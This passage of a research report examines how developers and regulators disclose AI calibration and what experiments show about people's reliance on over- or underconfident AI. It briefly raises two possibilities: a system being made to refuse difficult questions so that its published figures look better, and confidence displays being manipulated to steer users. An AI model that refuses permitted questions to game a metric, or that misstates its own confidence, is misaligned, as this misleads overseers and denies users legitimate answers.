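Even less information appears to be public about medical devices. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 1,012 devices. More than half gave no performance measure, so fewer than half could have reported calibration. The true share is probably much lower, because the summaries that do report performance usually give measures such as sensitivity. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain, but doctors and patients can't check it if it is unpublished.

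### NIST and the White House commitments

NIST publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. In its 2023 risk management framework, it calls for performance assessments "with associated measures of uncertainty". In early 2026 it added draft guidance on running automated benchmarks of language models and a report on the statistics of AI evaluation.

The statistical report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. If a system gets 740 of 1,000 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is 74%. If the 1,000 were a random sample, its accuracy on the wider range is uncertain by about 2.7 percentage points in either direction. Reporting that margin would improve many benchmark results. But the margin describes uncertainty about the test score, and a developer could report it correctly without testing the system's own confidence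 figures.

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are available. The reported terms cover safety teams, auditors and internal controls, and do not mention confidence figures. An auditor with access to a company's test data could still examine calibration if the company agreed to include it.

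### What developers have published

Developers sometimes report calibration when no law requires it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows that the expected calibration error of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. OpenAI ran the test itself and gave no margin of error. It was unusually candid in publishing a result that showed the version customers used was worse calibrated than the earlier version, which was not available to them.

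In 2024 OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and used it to test calibration. When researchers asked models for a percentage with each answer, all the models overstated their confidence, though the larger ones did so less. The researchers also asked each question 100 times and found that the share of identical answers was a better guide to accuracy for the strongest model tested. OpenAI released the questions, so outsiders can repeat the test, but developers can also train on them.

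Developers can report something close to calibration without measuring calibration itself. In 2025, for example, OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, using results from the system card released with GPT-5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

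The last column is derived from the others. The newer model got slightly fewer questions right but made far fewer mistakes, because it declined to answer about half the time. That is useful for a customer to know, but it only separates the questions the model answers from those it declines, and even the answers the newer model gave were wrong more often than right. The table doesn't show how often either model would be right when it states 90% confidence.

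*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic's best-known work on the subject, found that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. These were research models, so customers cannot treat the findings as test results for a product. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported 37.5% accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools, but omitted calibration error, which the exam also measures.

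Newer models have replaced all those described in these publications, and a developer is free to leave a calibration test out of its next release if the result is embarrassing.

### The regimes compared

The table compares these regimes with the main entries in a calibration statement. Only two explicitly call for calibration evidence, and both are voluntary.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Calibration | Margin of error | Subgroups | Tester | Retesting |
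|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named | Not named | When appropriate | Need not be named | Maintenance and updates described |
| US health-IT source attributes | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed | Not named; "validity" required | Not named | Through fairness measures | Named for external tests | Monitoring and update schedule |
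| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Not binding | No binding duty | Recommended | Recommended | Usually the manufacturer | Monitoring plan encouraged |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it | Named | Yes | Yes | Authors, with funding and conflicts disclosed | Not a continuing duty |
| Catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues | Voluntary | Measure and target required | Not required | Tested if the developer names them | Developer, with auditors able to check | At intervals the developer sets |
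| White House commitments | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | Outside auditor | Not in the reported terms |
| OpenAI's report on GPT-4 | Published in 2023 | ECE on one test | None | None | OpenAI | None promised |

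## Whether disclosure changes what overseers do

A calibration statement is useful only if overseers make better decisions after reading it. Few experiments have tested this directly, but many more have tested related questions, such as whether people make better decisions with well-calibrated figures and whether they can learn to correct poorly calibrated ones.

### Telling people that an AI is overconfident

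*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. In each of two online experiments, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose a city, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group.

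Participants did ten practice tasks, answered a survey and then did 30 more tasks. In the first experiment, they got no help. In the second, the researchers told participants before the practice that the AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", and gave an example of what that meant. These participants also learned whether each practice answer was right and, at the end of practice, how accurate the AI had been.

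Without help, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right, understandably, because they had no correct answers to compare it with. With help, 74% and 76% recognised the problem. About a quarter of those who had help still got the survey question wrong, although the researchers had told them the answer before the practice.

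| AI's average confidence | Help | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy from seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
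| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Over-reliance here means switching to a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means not switching to a right one. The under-reliance rates look very high, apparently because they include cases where the participant had already chosen the same city as the AI. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

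Help reduced over-reliance on the overconfident AI by about ten points but raised under-reliance by seven. Participants' trust in the AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as accurate as before. Because the AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, even a modest rise in under-reliance could cancel the benefit of accepting fewer wrong answers.

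When people learned that the underconfident AI was more accurate than it claimed, their trust in its answers fell from 5.0 to 4.4. Under-reliance barely changed, even though they now had reason to rely on the AI more. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI much as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

Help did not significantly improve accuracy in any group. With the overconfident AI, the gain was 0.8 points higher with help, with a 95% interval from about 2.4 points lower to 4 points higher. Help therefore probably did not recover all of the 4.7 points that people lost in the first experiment by working with the overconfident AI instead of the well-calibrated one.

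### What the experiment leaves open

The participants who were told the AI's status also got feedback on their practice answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the feedback. Separating them would take one group that got only the notice and another that got only the feedback. The researchers later retitled the paper *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. Its abstract describes the second experiment as a test of communicating calibration levels and reports the same pattern, but does not mention testing the notice and the feedback separately.

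The researchers also ran the experiments one after the other, so they did not randomly assign people to get help or go without. The groups differed in some ways. For example, 36% of those who got help with the overconfident AI had a master's degree, compared with 12% of those who worked with it unaided.

The example in the notice may also have misled people. It described an overconfident AI as one that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have treated the AI's 80% as 60% and relied on it too little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the notice about the underconfident AI also described a 20-point gap. That should have made people rely on the AI too much, but they didn't do so.

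Above all, the notice gave people a label and an invented example, but no measured frequency. With a one-line record like the pharmacist's ("225 of 300 interaction answers at this level were right"), an overseer can replace the 90% with 75%. Li and colleagues did not test that kind of disclosure, so their results are stronger evidence against status labels than against calibration statements in general.

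### Whether better figures lead to better decisions

Other experiments changed the confidence figures without telling people how accurate those figures were. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 20 difficult logic puzzles to 184 people. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI answered half the puzzles correctly, whereas people working alone in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

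The researchers called the AI calibrated on a puzzle if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles, but by only two points on the seven miscalibrated ones. People were far more likely to reject right answers on the miscalibrated puzzles, because the AI gave those answers with low confidence.

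This comparison is weak evidence about calibration in the ordinary sense, which is a property of many answers together. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the AI's confidence matched its correctness in eight cases and not in seven, so the labels were close to useless overall. Fregosi and colleagues sorted the puzzles into good and bad cases using the correct answers, which an overseer doesn't have. Their results are good evidence that people follow confidence labels, and that the labels do harm when they don't match the AI's correctness.

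*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what happens when a developer corrects its uncertainty estimates. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of the chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Some saw a neural network's original probabilities and others corrected ones. The correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

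It made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the probabilities, or to how much they said they trusted the system. The original errors were small, so people had little to notice. The researchers did not measure whether people made better decisions, which following the probabilities more closely does not guarantee.

A further change did have an effect. According to prospect theory, a theory of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people act as if high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. A standard formula for the probability that people perceive is

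w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71 for Americans, which means that people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. They therefore exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, so that an answer with about a 79% chance of being right would appear as roughly 90%. In both experiments, decisions followed the exaggerated figures significantly more closely than the calibrated ones.

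Overstating an AI's confidence can also improve people's accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which people answered either/or questions, saw an AI's advice with its confidence, and could then change their answers. They got more questions right when the researchers inflated the AI's confidence. The AI was better at these tasks than the people, but they relied too little on its advice when its stated confidence was lower.

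### Learning to correct a biased AI

People can also learn from experience what an AI's confidence figures mean. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people watch moving dots for a second and then judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour. The two colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns.

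| Pattern of confidence | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Shifted upwards (overconfident) | 55% | 87% |
| Shifted downwards (underconfident) | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 40 trials, people did as well with the biased figures as with the standard ones. People shown reversed confidence had much more difficulty. In the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

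The researchers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence c, the person believes its chance of being right is v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)).

The number b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the difference between v and the result. People can correct for an overconfident AI mostly by lowering b, but correcting for an AI whose confidence is reversed requires turning w from positive to negative, which many participants never did. On average, participants began by assuming that an AI stating 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time.

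The task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so people only had to find one cutoff. Under the paper's settings, the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it stated 80% confidence, but only about a quarter of the time when it stated 70%. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and an overseer would need many more cases to learn anything useful from their stated confidence.

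Practice also seems to help experts in a more realistic setting. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams alongside AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. One agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was "Christ", and its team immediately asked to mute it. Over whole games, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and these teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

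On other questions, the teams answered first, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations. The teams' error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournaments. The confidence scores can't have helped much, since they predicted who was right only slightly better than chance when a team and an agent disagreed. The players seem to have learned from watching the agents which ones to trust, and on which subjects.

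What people learn about one version of an AI system may be wrong for the next. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that an update that improves an AI's accuracy can still worsen the results people get with it if the new version makes mistakes where the old one was reliable. Similarly, someone who has learned to discount an overconfident system's confidence figures will discount them too much after the developer fixes them.

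### Why these results fit together

The experiments seem to disagree about how much calibration matters, but they changed different things and measured different results.

| Experiment | What was wrong with the confidence | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, without help | Average 10 points too high or too low | Gain in accuracy | About 7 points, against 12 with the well-calibrated AI |
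| Fregosi and colleagues | High on wrong answers, low on right ones | Gain in accuracy | 2 points, against 20 when it matched |
| Nizri and colleagues | ECE of 0.06 to 0.09 | How closely decisions followed the figures | Almost no change after correction |
| Stanford HAI | Exaggerated, from an AI better than its users | Accuracy | Higher than with unexaggerated confidence |
| Li and Steyvers | Shifted up or down, with feedback | Judging whether the AI was right | As good as with standard confidence after 40 trials |

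People mostly take an AI system's stated confidence at face value, at least at first. Small errors in that confidence change decisions too little for an experiment of this size to detect, but large errors make decisions substantially worse. People can learn to correct for a consistent bias if they get prompt feedback and the confidence figures are still informative.

The Stanford result fits because people make errors too. If they would otherwise ignore a good adviser, the adviser's exaggerated confidence helps by leading them to accept more of its advice. In the city experiment, the AI was only slightly better than the people (70% against about 65%), so they had much less to gain from accepting more of its answers, and the overconfident AI made their results worse. A developer can't know in advance which case applies, because the same system will have both expert and inexperienced users.

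Good uncertainty estimates may also not be enough to improve an overseer's decisions. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), which Nizri and colleagues summarise, showing an AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not improve their joint decisions, partly because people needed to know things the AI didn't in order to correct its mistakes.

### Stated accuracy, limitations and wording

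Companies already disclose overall accuracy more often than calibration. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), Rechkemmer and Yin showed participants a model's stated accuracy, its confidence in each prediction and, over time, its actual results. Stated and observed accuracy affected participants' trust in the model and their willingness to follow it more than its confidence did. An overseer may therefore pay more attention to "74% accurate" in a brochure than to a confidence of 90% beside a particular answer, although the confidence figure is more relevant to that answer if it is calibrated.

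People who know how accurate an AI system is may still use it poorly. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, told 27 people that an AI had answered about 76% of visual puzzles correctly. The participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI matched its past accuracy, they could have solved about 76% by accepting all its answers. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

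Telling people about a system's limitations has a modest effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a score for the risk of melanoma and another for how reliable the prediction was. One of five groups received an introduction that also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment. This was the only introduction that reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's actual performance.

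The 15 cases people happened to see affected their judgements much more than the introduction they had read, and those judgements did not steadily improve with experience. Participants rated their trust in the AI and estimated its accuracy but made no medical decisions, so the study can't show whether the disclosure would have led anyone to see a doctor.

Many chatbots give no number for their uncertainty, so their wording is a form of disclosure too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began replies with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

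People also infer confidence from other features of the text. Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) read a model's explanations, without seeing its numerical confidence, and judged how likely its answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match the model's internal confidence made their estimates more accurate.

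An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's, and the effect lasted after the AI was removed. Feedback on whether decisions were right reduced the effect. An overconfident system could therefore make overseers less likely to check their own work, even on cases where it gives no advice. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) points out that most earlier studies gave all users the same kind of assistance, and suggests adapting it to how over- or underconfident each user is.

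### Certification labels

A "tested independently" status resembles the certification labels that some organisations already award to AI and other digital services. In a 2023 study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Respondents said they would trust an AI system more, and be more willing to use it, if it had a label. The effect was larger for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy, but found it harder to see how one could settle worries about the system's performance.

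Wischnewski and colleagues got a weaker result in *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). Seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among those who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

Both studies measured trust, but a label that raises trust in every system that displays it does not help people tell good systems from bad ones. It could even raise over-reliance if people took "tested independently" to mean that the answers were right. In the city experiment, however, telling people that the AI was well calibrated left their over-reliance almost unchanged, at 29% against 28%.

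Labels can also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, by an independent measure of website safety. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements was slightly useful. An AI developer with badly calibrated uncertainty estimates would have a similar reason to seek out the least demanding tester.

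### What happened when laws required disclosure

Governments have required disclosure in many other fields, from mortgages to surgery, with poor results. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that most people do not read disclosures, do not understand those they do read, and can't apply them to the decision they face. Legislators keep adding disclosures anyway, because they cost little and few people object. Studies of behaviour support at least the first point. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos and colleagues tracked visits to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

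Even the best-known success of disclosure is doubtful. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades as a letter in the window, a very simple form of disclosure. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20%. But in 2019 Ho and colleagues found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. The fall was explained by the end of a large salmonella outbreak that had hit southern California before the grades were introduced.

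Disclosure can also make things worse by changing what the disclosing party does. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, whose deaths would have hurt their figures. Over the period studied, health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. A developer that had to publish calibration results could similarly make its system refuse difficult questions, or define the system's scope so narrowly that it excludes most ordinary use.

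In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who got a closer look at the jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The estimators discounted the advice too little to make up for the increase, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and that some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. A developer whose product displays "untested" beside every figure might likewise feel less obliged to test the figures.

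Some disclosures do work, usually because they give people a usable number when they are deciding. American payday lenders must state an annual interest rate, which many borrowers can't easily convert into a dollar cost. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Morse (2011) showed some borrowers how many dollars a typical loan would cost them over several months, compared with the cost on a credit card. Those borrowers were about 11% less likely to borrow again over the next four months. The effect was modest, but these were real customers making decisions about their own money.

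### Professionals, long use and independent testing

Most of the experiments on AI confidence used volunteers recruited online, who worked on unfamiliar tasks for less than half an hour. In Li and Steyvers' experiment, the median participant finished in about nine minutes and could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents. By contrast, a hospital pharmacist has years of training, uses the same system every day and can harm someone by making a mistake.

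Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's estimated probabilities for conditions visible in chest X-rays. The estimates did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave them too little weight and did not account for the AI having used the same image they did. Skill can even cause errors. The strongest trivia teams were particularly likely to stick to a wrong answer when one of their agents agreed with it.

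Over months of use, overseers might learn what a system's figures mean, as the volunteers did over 50 trials, or they might stop looking at the figures, as people tend to do with warnings that appear constantly. Pharmacists would rarely get the immediate feedback that made learning possible in the laboratory, because many wrong answers about drugs have no visible consequences. Experiments of less than an hour can't show which effect would be stronger.

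None of the experiments on AI confidence varied who had verified the figures. The study of seals is the closest, and it suggests that the tester's name matters only to people who know and trust the tester. A better test would show pharmacists the same record, "225 of 300 answers at this level were right", and attribute it at random to the developer, to a university or to nobody. If pharmacists who saw the university's name did not use the figure more, there would be little reason to show the tester's name on the screen, though independent testing would still be worthwhile for making the figure accurate.

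### Corrected figures and rules for action

The evidence favours correcting a figure over warning people about it. The second city experiment allows a fair comparison because the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and gave them all feedback. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points among those who saw well-calibrated figures, and by 8.0 points among those who saw figures ten points too high with a notice about the overconfidence. Subtracting ten points from each figure would therefore have helped more than the notice did.

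An overseer also can't learn from a general warning which answers to doubt. In the 1,000-answer example, 90 of the 600 answers given at 90% confidence were wrong, 75 about drug interactions and 15 about doses. A pharmacist who was warned that the system is overconfident might check all 600, or stop using the system. If the screen showed 75% for interactions and 95% for doses, the pharmacist could check the 300 answers about interactions and find 75 of the 90 errors.

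The original figure and the count behind the correction should remain available, because a correction from one test may not hold for the next version. Exaggerating the figures to offset people's caution, as Nizri and colleagues did, would be a mistake in a disclosure. It may bring decisions closer to the system's predictions, but it would make the displayed number false and mislead expert users who already interpret the figures correctly. Li and colleagues also worry that companies could manipulate confidence to steer users towards choices that harm them.

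A rule for when to accept the AI's answer may work better still. In a second experiment on visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave 20 people an AI's probabilities for every possible answer. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, and the participants on 60.5%. The researchers then calculated that accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise keeping the person's answer, would have given the right answer 69.5% of the time.

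Most of that improvement came from accepting more right answers. The participants had accepted 76% of the AI's right answers, while the rule would have accepted 95% but caught fewer of its errors (31% against 37.5%). The researchers calculated this after the experiment from the same people's responses, so a new group might do less well. The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities being informative. On law-school admission questions, people who saw a different model's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers, while those who read its written explanations did much better (72.5% right, against 47% with probabilities).

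Other evidence supports this. People in the road-salting experiments did best when they had both a probability and advice on what to do. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI estimates better, hospitals should usually assign each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist, and seldom to both. For the pharmacist, the line beside an answer about drug interactions could read "75% of such answers were right. Check before dispensing." The hospital would choose the threshold for advising a check.

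People can't correct the figures from a system that nobody has tested, so a rule is the only option there. The label "Untested" alone would probably work much like the "overconfident" notice, making people trust the answers less without showing them which ones to doubt. "Untested: confirm with a second source" at least gives them something to do. If the hospital has graded answers of its own, it could also let staff practise on a few dozen after each update, showing them the right answer every time. Practice of this kind is the only help that clearly taught people to correct a biased figure, but it took nine minutes in a task about judging coloured dots, and pharmacists would need longer.
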